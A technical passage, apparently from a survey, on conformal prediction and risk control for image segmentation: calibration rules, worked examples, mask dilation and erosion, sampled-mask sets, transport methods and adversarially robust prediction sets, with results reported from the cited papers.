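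If the new image's loss were known, we could define $\theta'$ as the smallest value at which the average of all $m+1$ losses is at most $\epsilon$. The actual rule replaces the new loss with $B$, which is at least as large, so $\hat\theta$ is no smaller than $\theta'$. Since losses never rise with $\theta$, the new image's loss at $\hat\theta$ is at most its loss at $\theta'$. Because $\theta'$ does not depend on the order of the images, and under exchangeability each of the $m+1$ is equally likely to be the new one, the new image's expected loss at $\theta'$ equals the expected average of all $m+1$ losses, which is at most $\epsilon$.

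When the loss is either 0 or 1 and $B=1$, the rule reduces to the rank formula from ordinary calibration. Davenport uses this equivalence to derive his confidence sets a second way, setting the loss to 1 whenever the inner set extends beyond the true mask. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the rule is not very conservative. If the images are independent and their losses change smoothly enough with $\theta$, the expected loss is at least $\epsilon - 2B/(m+1)$.

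The proof fails if a larger set can have a larger loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to $B$, however low the target is. They fix this by replacing each image's loss at $\theta$ with its largest loss at $\theta$ or any larger value. This restores the guarantee but enlarges the sets unless the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same operation to the average loss, which gives a lower curve but omits the correction term. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees for more general algorithms that tune several parameters at once.

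### An example with ten images

Suppose an analyst has ten annotated street scenes with 12 classes and uses the share of missing labels as the loss, so $B=1$. These invented losses are for four cut-offs fixed in advance:

| Image | Cut-off 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
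| 5 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Labels per pixel | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

For a target of 20 percent, the total plus 1 may be at most $11 \times 0.2 = 2.2$, so the total may be at most 1.2, and the cut-off of 0.20 passes. Without the correction term, the analyst would accept 0.50, where the average calibration loss is 19.4 percent. For a target of 10 percent, the total may be at most 0.1, and only the cut-off of 0.01 passes. Each pixel then has almost six labels on average, although the calibration loss is below 1 percent. For a target of 5 percent, no cut-off passes, so every pixel gets all 12 labels.

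With so few images, the correction term takes up most of the permitted error. If 100 images had the same average losses, a target of 10 percent would allow a mean loss of 9.1 percent, and the cut-off of 0.05 would meet the target with 2.9 labels per pixel. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives the minimum sample size as $m \ge B/\epsilon - 1$, which is 9 images for a target of 10 percent and 99 for 1 percent. At that minimum, every calibration loss must be zero.

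A tighter bound on the new image's loss makes the correction smaller. *RALC* (Yin, 2026) uses this to update road-scene networks with only ten calibration images. Fine-tuning for rain or darkness also changes labels in normal daytime scenes, and Yin limits the expected net increase in errors there to about 9,700 pixels per image, or 1 percent. Adopting $k$ changed labels can add at most $k$ errors, so $k$, which depends on the image, replaces $B$ as the bound. The calibration losses plus $k$ may total at most 11 times the limit, or about 107,000 pixels. An update that changes more labels than that can't pass as a whole, but a selection of its changes can. Dropping a change that corrected an error raises the error count, so the loss is not monotone, and Yin uses its running maximum.

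On 500 images of bad weather or darkness, Yin measured the mean intersection over union, a score for the overlap between predicted and true regions. The network SegFormer-B2 scored 32.6 percent before the update, 33.8 with a rule that adopted all or none of an image's changes, 37.0 with a rule that adopted selected changes, and 41.4 with every change adopted unchecked. With 250 calibration images, the two rules gave the same result because both adopted the full update.

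### Average and high-probability control

Conformal risk control gives a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets, so a particular calibration set can give a threshold whose expected loss exceeds the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,781 images of intestinal polyps, using the network PraNet and a target of 10 percent missed polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each, the measured loss averaged 9.87 percent with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45 percent of the splits exceeded the target, though some of the variation between splits comes from measuring the loss on only 781 test images.

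Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give the two-level alternative. If $R(\theta)$ is the expected loss on a new image, their method ensures that

$$\Pr\left[R(\hat\theta) \le \epsilon\right] \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. The images must be independent, not just exchangeable. For each $\theta$, the analyst computes an upper confidence bound on $R(\theta)$ and takes the smallest value from which the bound stays below $\epsilon$. The simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the average calibration loss. With 1,000 images and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, that average must then be below 6.6 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for conformal risk control. Bates and colleagues recommend a tighter bound that exploits low variance in the losses. Even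 with the exact binomial bound and no errors, 90 percent confidence in an error rate of at most 10 percent takes 22 images instead of 9.

Huang, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, measured how much the stronger guarantee enlarges prediction sets on the same polyp images. They wanted the average loss over the worst tenth of images to stay below 20 percent for at least 80 percent of calibration sets. Average control kept the loss below that limit for 65 percent of calibration sets, and high-probability control did so for 83 percent. The median prediction set grew from 7.98 to 8.45 times the polyp's area. With another measure, which weights large losses more heavily, the success rate rose from 58 to 93 percent and the median size from 1.74 to 2.74 times the polyp's area.

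High-probability control also works for losses that are not monotone. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses one minus the intersection over union as its running example. However, high-probability control needs many images. Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026), in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, chose average control because too few of their images contained the rarer kind of error to support high-probability bounds.

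### How many labels the sets contain

A set that contains every label is always valid, so an achieved error rate means little without the size of the sets. Mossina and colleagues calibrated PSPNet on Cityscapes and on the aerial images of LoveDA, and SegFormer on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes. They divided each validation set at random into calibration and test images and averaged the results over ten divisions. For the expected share of missing labels, they found:

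| Dataset | Target | Measured error | Labels per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 19 classes | 5% | 4.1% | 1.00 |
| Cityscapes | 1% | 0.6% | 1.23 |
| Cityscapes | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.00 |
| ADE20K, 150 classes | 10% | 9.8% | 1.36 |
| ADE20K | 5% | 4.8% | 2.47 |
| ADE20K | 1% | 0.8% | 15.3 |
| LoveDA, 7 classes | 10% | 10.0% | 2.65 |
| LoveDA | 5% | 4.9% | 4.07 |
| LoveDA | 1% | 0.8% | 6.35 |

All the error rates met their targets, but the sets differed greatly in usefulness. On Cityscapes, the ordinary mask already satisfied the 5 percent target. On LoveDA, the sets for the 1 percent target kept an average of 6.35 of the 7 labels per pixel, so they ruled out very little.

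The share target gave similar results. To cover 95 percent of the pixels in 99 percent of Cityscapes images, the sets needed 1.21 labels per pixel, and to cover 99 percent of the pixels they needed 2.56. In both cases the sets missed the target on 1.1 percent of test images, which differs from the allowed 1 percent by no more than the variation between runs. Two other Cityscapes results, for success in 90 percent of images, are probably swapped in the paper, because they give smaller sets for covering 99 percent of the pixels than for 95. When every pixel had to be covered, the sets contained almost all 19 labels at most pixels of the example image. The 99 percent target still allows the sets to miss about 21,000 pixels in a Cityscapes image, which could include several distant pedestrians.

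Munim and colleagues tested open-vocabulary segmenters, which accept a list of class names along with the image. They calibrated on ADE20K with 150 names, aiming to miss at most 10 percent of true labels. For CAT-Seg with a large image encoder, the sets averaged 1.91 labels per pixel. When the list grew to 845 names, the same cut-off missed 15.2 percent of the true labels that came from the original list. The sets grew only to 2.16 labels per pixel, when meeting the target would have taken 3.47. The guarantee failed because the network's score for each name depended on the other names in the list, so lengthening the list after calibration changed the scoring rule.

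Scoring each name against a fixed reference list solved this without retraining. For CAT-Seg and a similar model, SED, it added at most one label per pixel compared with recalibrating with all 845 names. Two models whose scores never depended on the other names needed far larger sets, with 46 and 99 labels per pixel. Munim and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name marked pixels, but it left out the true label so often that risk control returned all 845 names.

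### Margins around a predicted mask

Some networks, especially those built into commercial equipment, output only a finished mask. For masks with one object and a background, *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) builds an outer set by dilating the predicted mask. Each dilation adds every pixel that shares an edge with the mask. The nonconformity score of a calibration image is the number of dilations needed until the mask contains a chosen share of the true object's pixels. The number of dilations for new images is set by applying the rank formula to these scores.

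With PraNet and polyp images, covering 99 percent of the polyp in 90 percent of cases took 17.5 dilations on average. The measured coverage was 89.8 percent over 36 random splits, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The set was on average 1.78 times as large as the predicted mask. Mossina and Friedrich also built sets by lowering the cut-off on the network's scores, with the same targets:

| Images meeting the target | Share of polyp covered | Size with dilation | Size with lower cut-off |
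|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.78 | 8.95 |
| 95% | 90% | 3.09 | 3.01 |
| 95% | 99% | 4.14 | 15.19 |

Lowering the score cut-off and dilating the predicted mask work about equally well when they can miss a tenth of the polyp. Dilation does better when they have to recover almost all of it, because it adds only a band around the mask, while the cut-off has to fall so low that it lets in unrelated patches with noisy scores. Dilation does worse if the network overlooks a second polyp far from the first, because it can reach that polyp only by including everything in between. It also can't grow an empty mask.

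The guarantee also limits only how much of the true mask the set misses. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) applied dilation to the outlines of fields, and a margin of two pixels was enough to contain the true field with 80 percent probability. This does not guarantee good overlap, because a mask much larger than the field also contains it. The paper instead offers several candidate masks. The next section covers other methods, which use spatial structure to shape the sets.

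### Shrinking a mask to limit false positives

A surgeon deciding what to remove may care more about healthy tissue wrongly marked as diseased. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) therefore calibrates an inner mask. It shrinks the prediction either by raising the cut-off above 0.5 or by erosion, which reverses dilation by removing the outermost layer of pixels. The loss is the number of false-positive pixels left in the inner mask, divided by the area of the original prediction.

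The false positives left in the inner mask are divided by the area of the original prediction, so the ratio never rises as the mask shrinks. If they were divided by the area of the inner mask, it could. Take a prediction of 100 pixels with 10 false positives. If shrinking removes 20 correct pixels and no false ones, the false share of the inner mask rises from 10 to 12.5 percent, while the ratio to the original area stays at 10 percent.

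Mossina and Friedrich tested both methods on the polyp images with 250 calibration images, ten random splits and a target of 90 percent of images within the tolerance:

| Tolerated false positives | Images within tolerance, original mask | Higher cut-off | Area kept | Erosion | Area kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.9% | 93.1% | 70.1% | 89.7% | 57.8% |
| 1% | 16.5% | 92.6% | 53.2% | 90.2% | 27.4% |
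| 0.1% | 0.5% | 91.4% | 47.3% | 91.1% | 11.2% |

Both methods come close to the target or exceed it. But at a tolerance of 1 percent, the higher cut-off discards almost half of the predicted area, and erosion discards nearly three quarters. An empty mask would satisfy any tolerance, just as a set of all labels satisfies any coverage target.

The claim is also weaker because the tolerance is a fraction of the original mask area, not of the area kept. If an inner mask keeps 27 percent of the original area and the tolerance is 1 percent, up to 3.7 percent of the kept pixels may be false positives. If the mask keeps less than 1 percent of the area, all the kept pixels may be false positives. Mossina and Friedrich show a case in which the remaining mask contains only false positives.

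### Accepting and rejecting single pixels

A system can also withhold uncertain labels instead of adding more. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* fine-tunes a network to output two uncertainty scores per pixel, one for ambiguity in the image and one for gaps in the network's knowledge. For each predicted class, the method chooses the loosest thresholds that keep the error rate among accepted calibration pixels within the target. It leaves all other pixels unlabeled.

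The experiments used three networks on street scenes filmed from bicycles in Lisbon, with the classes path, object and background. For a target error of 5 percent, the share of pixels accepted and the share of those that were wrong were:

| Network | Path | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 99.8% accepted, 1.4% wrong | 69.2% accepted, 4.9% wrong | 99.0% accepted, 1.3% wrong |
| Mask2Former | 100.0% accepted, 1.4% wrong | 84.4% accepted, 27.0% wrong | 99.8% accepted, 5.9% wrong |
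| SegFormer | 99.8% accepted, 44.2% wrong | 93.0% accepted, 14.0% wrong | 100.0% accepted, 4.1% wrong |

Four of the nine error rates exceed the target, some by a large factor. SegFormer's error rate for path is hard to reconcile with its listed precision of 92.9 percent for that class, which implies that only about 7 percent of the pixels labelled path were wrong before any rejection. Mask2Former's object results are easier to explain. Its uncertainty scores barely differed between correct and incorrect pixels, so rejecting uncertain pixels removed few errors.

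The calibration rule also fails to meet three requirements of the proof of conformal risk control. It has no correction term. It treats pixels as the samples, although pixels within a frame and in neighbouring video frames depend strongly on each other. The error rate among accepted pixels can also rise as the thresholds tighten, because the number of accepted pixels falls too. An analyst could fix all three problems by using the standard rule with whole video sequences as the calibration samples. The loss for each sequence would be the number of accepted pixels that are wrong divided by the total number of pixels, which never rises as the system rejects more pixels.

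## Prediction sets that respect spatial structure

A threshold set gives each pixel its own list of labels and does not restrict how labels combine across pixels. Suppose a distant animal covers 100 pixels and could be a sheep or a cow, and calibration lowers the cut-off so far that every pixel gets the set {sheep, cow}. Two masks would be enough to cover the truth, one all sheep and one all cow. The threshold set contains $2^{100}$ masks, about $10^{30}$, and nearly all of them are speckled mixtures of the two labels that could not match a real animal.

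The coverage guarantee still holds, but the set is less informative than it could be. It allows any number of cow pixels from 0 to 100, although only 0 and 100 make sense. It also cannot represent regions that change label together. If a fence post divides the animal in two, both halves must belong to the same species, but the set includes masks that label the head as cow and the body as sheep.

### Sets built from sampled masks

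In *CONSIGN*, Viti, Karabelas and Holler (2025) compare several predictions for the same image to find which pixels change together. Their method therefore needs a model that can produce different score maps for one input. They used U-Nets with dropout, which switches off random units in each run; a probabilistic U-Net designed to generate varied masks; and an ensemble of six separately trained networks.

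The method averages the sampled score maps to get a mean map $\mu$. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in which the samples vary most, much as principal components compress the logits in robustness verification. Viti and colleagues keep only the first two or five directions. Each candidate mask comes from moving the mean along these directions and taking the top label at every pixel:

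$$\text{mask}(i,j) = \arg\max_l \Big[\mu + \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k u_k\Big](i,j,l), \qquad A_k \le c_k \le B_k .$$

The interval for $c_k$ is centred midway between a low and a high quantile of the samples' coefficients. Its width is proportional to the distance between those quantiles, to the singular value of the direction, and to a factor $\lambda$ set during calibration.

For the animal behind the fence post, suppose three sampled maps give the following leads of cow over sheep, the same at every pixel of a half:

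| Sample | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

The mean leads are 0.10 and 0.06, and the only direction of variation raises or lowers both by the same amount. If the permitted shift runs from −0.3 to 0.3, the set contains three masks. Both halves are cow for shifts above −0.06, and both are sheep for shifts below −0.10. For shifts in between, the left half is cow and the right half is sheep. This last mask is implausible, but the set excludes the other $10^{30}$ or so implausible masks.

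To calibrate $\lambda$, the analyst increases it in small steps until the sets contain the true masks of enough calibration images. With 100 images and a target of 90 percent, that means at least 91 images. There are too many combinations of coefficients to try them all, so an optimizer searches for one that reproduces the true mask. If it misses a combination that works, $\lambda$ ends up larger than necessary, which enlarges the sets but leaves the guarantee intact. If too many images have no combination that works, for instance because all the samples missed the same objects, the method stops at a maximum $\lambda$ and reports that it found no valid set.

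The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, some mask in the set agrees with the true one up to a tolerance $\beta$. Viti and colleagues measure agreement by taking the share of each class's true pixels that the mask labels correctly and averaging these shares over the classes. This measure is lenient for small objects. In a lung scan whose only classes are background and cancer, a mask with a perfect background passes at $\beta = 0.9$ if it finds just over 80 percent of the tumour. A mask four times too large can also pass, since a 400-pixel mask that contains a 100-pixel tumour in a 128 by 128 image scores 99 percent.

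Viti and colleagues tested CONSIGN on two collections of heart scans, one of lung scans and two selections of everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. They estimated the sizes of the prediction sets with a formula that ecologists use to count species, which infers the number of distinct masks from how many appear only once or twice among random draws. CONSIGN's sets were consistently smaller than threshold sets, by several orders of magnitude on the lung scans, where the probabilistic U-Net supplied the samples. The gain was less pronounced with dropout. The formula probably understates the difference, because 1,000 draws without a repeat give an estimate of 500,500 even if the set contains $10^{30}$ masks.

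On the photographs with vehicles, ten random masks from each set included an acceptable one as often as the target required. The targets were modest, between 65 and 75 percent, and each test used only 46 images. One of the heart collections has 598 calibration and test images from 45 patients. If the random splits placed scans of the same patient in both the calibration and test sets, the measured coverage is weak evidence of coverage for new patients.

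Calibration took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with at most a minute for threshold sets, but drawing 1,000 masks for a new image took at most about three seconds with either method. In one demanding setting on heart scans, the calibrated factor $\lambda$ ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 over five random splits when using two directions, but only from 0.7 to 1.0 when using five directions.

### Spreading scores over similar pixels

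Viti and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, which averages each pixel's scores with those of its neighbours in a 7 by 7 window before thresholding. It did about as well as plain thresholding. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* uses *random-walk conformal prediction*, which also averages scores, but over pixels that look alike rather than neighbouring ones. This method handles masks with one structure and a background.

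The method needs a second network, DINOv3, a large vision model trained on natural images, to describe every pixel with a feature vector. It links each pixel to the 20 pixels with the most similar vectors, and gives a link the weight $\exp(-50\,d)$, where $d$ is the cosine distance between the two vectors. After scaling each pixel's weights to add up to 1, the method collects them in a matrix $P$ and replaces the network's probability map $S^{(0)}$ step by step:

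$$S^{(t+1)} = P\,S^{(t)} .$$

After ten steps, the method thresholds the result as usual and sets the cut-off by conformal risk control.

Spreading the scores helps because networks tend to give nearly every pixel a probability close to 0 or 1. If the network gives a pixel inside an organ a probability of 0.001, a plain threshold set can include that pixel only by lowering the cut-off to 0.001, which also includes every other pixel above that value. But if 16 of the pixel's 20 lookalikes have a probability of 0.99, the other four have 0.01, and all the weights are equal, one spreading step raises its score to 0.79.

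The researchers calibrated with only 20 images and a target of at most 10 percent missed pixels. The table gives the size of each set relative to the network's original mask, followed by its Dice score, which is twice the area shared with the true mask divided by the sum of the two areas:

| Structure | Threshold | Dilation | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle, MRI | 1.88, 72.6% | 1.83, 72.3% | 1.36, 82.9% |
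| Right ventricle, MRI | 2.39, 59.6% | 2.64, 56.2% | 1.35, 80.6% |
| Heart, ultrasound | 1.39, 74.1% | 1.74, 66.8% | 1.23, 79.8% |
| Pancreas, CT | 50.6, 11.8% | 17.4, 25.2% | 4.3, 49.6% |

The random-walk sets covered between 92 and 96 percent of the true structure on average, about as much as the threshold sets. The dilated masks covered 97 to 98 percent, so some of their extra size increased coverage.

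The small calibration set makes the threshold method look particularly bad. With 20 images, the correction term in conformal risk control limits the average calibration loss to 5.5 percent for a target of 10 percent, and to 0.25 percent for a target of 5 percent. At the 5 percent target, the threshold sets for the pancreas grew to 140 times the size of the original mask, and the random-walk sets to 16 times. More calibration images would help both methods. On the ultrasound images, calibrating with 100 images instead of 20 raised the random walk's Dice score from 79.8 to 82.7 percent.

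Some of the gain comes from better segmentation rather than better calibration. With a lenient target of 20 percent missed pixels, the random-walk masks of the left ventricle had a higher Dice score than the network's original masks (88.1 versus 87.0 percent), and the results were similar for the right ventricle and the ultrasound images. DINOv3 evidently supplies information that the small U-Net lacked. But too much averaging blurs the boundaries. On the ultrasound images, increasing the random walk from ten steps to 50 lowered the Dice score from 79.8 to 73.5 percent.

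As with plain thresholding, the guarantee limits only the average share of missed pixels. This calibration does not provide the stronger guarantee described in the paper's introduction, that the whole structure lies inside the set with high probability. Even the weaker guarantee does not strictly hold in the experiments, because the researchers chose the number of neighbours, the weight factor and the number of steps based on Dice scores on the calibration set.

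The random walk produces smoother outlines, but its output is still a single outer region. If two patches of the image are either both tumour or both healthy, the region includes both but does not indicate that they must have the same label.

### Several whole masks for one object

In a satellite image, a faint line across a field may be a tractor track or the boundary between two farms. If it is a boundary between two fields of equal size and the network merges them, the predicted mask has an intersection over union of 0.5 with each field, because half of the mask lies in the other field. Widening the mask makes the overlap worse. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* therefore returns several different masks, for example one covering both fields and one covering a single field. The user picks a pixel, and the method guarantees that at least one mask overlaps sufficiently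 with the object there.

The method needs a model with an adjustable setting that changes which pixels it groups into one object. For fields, the setting is the threshold of a watershed algorithm, which merges neighbouring regions as the threshold rises. For cars, the researchers used the Segment Anything Model, which produces three masks per query, and varied both which mask they used and its probability cut-off.

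For each setting, calibration records the queries on which the resulting mask exceeds a chosen overlap $\tau$. It then looks for the smallest group of settings that together succeed on a share $1-\alpha$ of the queries. Suppose there are ten queries and three settings:

| Setting | Queries with sufficient overlap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 0.5 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 0.8 | 1, 2, 9 |

No single setting succeeds on more than six queries, but 0.2 and 0.5 together succeed on eight. For a target of 80 percent, the method would return the masks from these two settings for every new query. A target of 90 percent requires all three. No group reaches 100 percent, because every setting fails on query 10.

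The first of the procedure's two versions uses the same calibration data to search for the smallest group, drop masks that overlap another by more than 90 percent, and then recompute the guaranteed overlap. Because the same data determine both the settings and the overlap, the guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of infinitely many calibration queries.

The finite-sample version splits the calibration queries in two. It uses the first half to rank the settings, starting with the one that succeeds most often, then repeatedly adding the one that solves the most remaining queries. It uses the second half to choose how many settings to take from the top of the list, applying conformal risk control with a loss of 1 when no mask has enough overlap. Taking more settings never removes a mask, so the loss never rises. The guarantee then holds for any number of independent queries,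 although the sets can be larger because the method can't search freely for the smallest group.

Both versions were tested on the same queries:

| | Fields | Cells | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required overlap $\tau$ | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Target | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Best single setting | 66.3% | 80.3% | 66.1% |
| Asymptotic version | 79.7% | 83.5% | 84.3% |
| Finite-sample version | 77.9% | 81.6% | 89.3% |

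The asymptotic results use the recomputed overlaps of 0.696, 0.760 and 0.842, so the car result is for a stricter requirement than the one in the first row. The car result falls 5.7 points short of its target, about twice the sampling error of a test with 121 queries. Calibrating on only 105 queries adds variation. Providing several masks helps most with fields and cars, where the network often groups the wrong regions. Most errors with cells concern only the exact boundary. After near-duplicates were removed, most sets contained three masks or fewer.

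The finite-sample guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the field and cell experiments, because queries from the same image, like its pixels, are not independent. The 925 calibration queries for cells came from only 30 images, and the researchers divided queries rather than images between the two halves. Using one query per image would restore independence.

The underlying model limits what any version can achieve. For fields, the researchers could not guarantee an overlap above 0.8 for 90 percent of queries, because even the best setting for each query left more than 10 percent of them below 0.8. They settled for an overlap above 0.7 for 80 percent of queries. Trying more settings helps only if one of them produces the missing mask. With 11 watershed thresholds instead of 110, they could not meet even the lower target. The researchers chose the targets after looking at this limit on the calibration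 data, which they acknowledge is a mild form of using the data twice.

The guarantee also does not identify which mask is the good one. A farmer who clicks on a field can choose the right outline from three candidates, but an automatic system that needs a single mask has to choose one without a guarantee.

### Transport and flow methods

Statisticians have developed more general ways to shape conformal sets for outputs with many numbers. One approach extends ranks to vectors, which have no natural order. It computes an optimal transport map, which moves a cloud of error vectors onto a simple reference shape, such as a ball, with the least total squared movement. The nonconformity score is the mapped vector's distance from the centre of the ball. *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction* (2025) and *Multivariate Conformal Prediction using Optimal Transport* (2025) take this approach.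 *Beyond Uncertainty Sets* (2025) uses transport as a cumulative distribution function for vectors, with a finite-sample coverage guarantee, and *Minimum Volume Optimal Transport for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) aims for the smallest sets.

Fang, Tan and Huang (2026), in *TRACE*, derive the score from a generative model instead. A diffusion model learns to recognize the noise $\varepsilon$ that someone has added to an output $y$ for a given input $x$. If $y_t$ is the noisy output at noise level $t$ and $\hat\varepsilon$ the model's estimate of the noise, the score is the average error over several levels and random draws:

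$$s(x,y) = \text{average of } \left\| \varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon(y_t, t, x) \right\|^2 .$$

The model identifies noise more accurately on typical outputs than on implausible ones, so implausible outputs get higher scores. Ordinary split calibration then sets the threshold. Coverage holds for any number of random draws in the score, but more draws make the sets more precise. Unlike a box or an ellipsoid, such a set can consist of disconnected regions. For the distant animal, it could contain the segmentation that labels the whole animal a sheep and the one that labels it a cow, but nothing in between.

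The difficulty lies in using the set. Anyone can check whether a given mask belongs to it by computing the score, but there is no list of its members. Harris (2026), in *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions*, offers a way to draw members from a set of this kind. Starting from any output $y$, the method follows the slope of the score $S$ until it reaches the threshold $R_\ell$:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -\lambda\,\big(S(y) - R_\ell\big)\,\frac{\nabla S(y)}{\|\nabla S(y)\|^2} .$$

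Here $\lambda$ only controls how fast the outputs move. Outputs above the threshold move inwards and those below it move outwards, so all end on the boundary of the set. The method needs no training. For smooth scores, 20 steps were enough, but for scores with kinks the method did not converge to the required precision. The draws also depend on the starting points and can miss distant parts of the boundary.

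Harris tested the method on outputs the size of small images, but not on segmentation. The largest outputs were maps of temperature and precipitation with 64 by 128 points, or 8,192 values, about a thousandth of the number of logits for a CamVid image. These data were correlated in time, so the coverage guarantee did not apply. Harris notes that explicit transport maps scale poorly with dimension. Fang and colleagues report sets up to 100 times smaller than those of earlier density-based methods, but for problems with high-dimensional inputs, whereas segmentation also has very high-dimensional outputs.

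Methods that rely on slopes or added noise also have trouble with true masks, because a label cannot change by a small amount. An analyst could encode each label as a row of 0s with a single 1, but with 19 classes, a full-size Cityscapes mask would then have about 40 million numbers. The TRACE score would require a generative model of such masks for each street scene.

Logits vary continuously, so these methods are a more natural fit for robustness verification, where a better-shaped set could replace the error box. The scaled maximum score used in robustness verification would suit Harris's method poorly because the score's gradient usually involves only one logit at a time. A smooth score would avoid this problem, but reaching a verdict on a pixel requires a bound over the whole set, and sampling members of the set cannot provide one. If a large neural network computes the score that defines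 the set, finding that bound would be another verification problem.

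## When deployed images differ from the calibration data

Even a prediction set with a well-chosen shape has guaranteed coverage only if new images are exchangeable with the calibration images. This assumption fails if someone tampers with a new image, if a hospital buys a different scanner, or if the images are successive frames from a moving car. Each case has a remedy, but it either makes the sets larger or weakens the guarantee.

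### Enlarging the sets against an attacker

An ordinary prediction set contains every label whose nonconformity score is at most the calibrated threshold. An attacker has to push the true label's score above the threshold to make the set miss it. If the analyst can bound how far any permitted perturbation moves the score, raising the threshold by that amount restores coverage.

Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, obtain this bound from a network verifier. Their score $s(x,y)$ is one minus the probability that the network gives label $y$. The inference-time form of their method keeps the ordinary threshold $R_\ell$. For a received image $\tilde x$, it uses each label's lowest possible score within the attack radius $r$:

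$$C(\tilde x) = \Big\{\, y : \min_{\|x'-\tilde x\| \le r} s(x',y) \le R_\ell \Big\}.$$

The attacker moved the clean image by at most $r$, so the clean image lies within $r$ of $\tilde x$. The minimum score within that distance is therefore no higher than the clean image's score, and the robust set contains every label that the ordinary set would contain for the clean image.

The calibration-time form replaces each calibration score with its highest possible value within radius $r$, computes the threshold from these larger scores, and then treats new images as usual. An attacked image's score can't exceed the highest score within $r$ of its clean version, and that highest score is exchangeable with the scores used for calibration.

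At the CamVid pixel from earlier, the softmax scores were 0.39 for sky, 0.33 for tree and 0.22 for building, so a cut-off of 0.25 gives the prediction set {sky, tree}. If the verifier finds that some perturbation might raise the building score to 0.26, the inference-time form adds building to the set. The calibration-time form would instead lower the cut-off for every image, perhaps to 0.21, which also adds building here.

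The calibration-time form doesn't run the verifier in deployment, but a different attack radius requires a new calibration. For the larger of two small-image classifiers that Jeary and colleagues tested, the verifier took 7.2 seconds per image, or nine hours for 4,500 calibration images. The inference-time form can use a different radius for each image but has to run the verifier every time.

Jeary and colleagues aimed for 90 percent coverage and attacked the test images with perturbations of length 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on the other two datasets. The table gives coverage under attack, followed by the average number of labels per set:

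| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | TinyImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets | 87.8%, 1.7 | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| Smoothed scores | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| Smoothed and rescaled scores | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
| Verifier at inference | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |
| Verifier at calibration | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

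The attack lowered the coverage of the ordinary sets to only one or two percentage points below the target, yet the verified sets were about two to three times as large. A stronger attack might have lowered coverage further, but the verified sets' coverage of 96 to 99 percent suggests that the bounds are loose. The smoothing methods used 1,024 noisy runs per image. Without rescaling, the correction for estimation error was so large that the sets contained every label.

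Lipschitz constants give a bound that is much faster to compute. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a perturbation of length $r$ changes the score by at most $L_n L_s r$, where $L_n$ is the Lipschitz constant of the network and $L_s$ is that of the function that turns its outputs into scores. Adding this amount to the threshold makes the set robust. Because the shift is the same for every image, the calibration-time and inference-time forms are equivalent.

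On ImageNet, at radius 0.02, the resulting sets covered 97.4 percent of images and took 0.012 seconds each. They contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average, which is too many for most uses. A smoothing method with 1,024 runs took 7.9 seconds and returned all 1,000 labels.

An operator can also keep the ordinary sets and calculate how much an attack could reduce their coverage. Massena and colleagues take separate annotated images, count how often the true label's worst-case score stays below the threshold, and use the count to calculate a lower confidence bound on coverage that holds for all attack radii simultaneously. With 5,000 images and a confidence of 0.9999, an observed share of 85 percent guarantees coverage of about 82 percent. Two earlier papers derived such guarantees without separate images, which Massena and colleagues identify as a form of overfitting.

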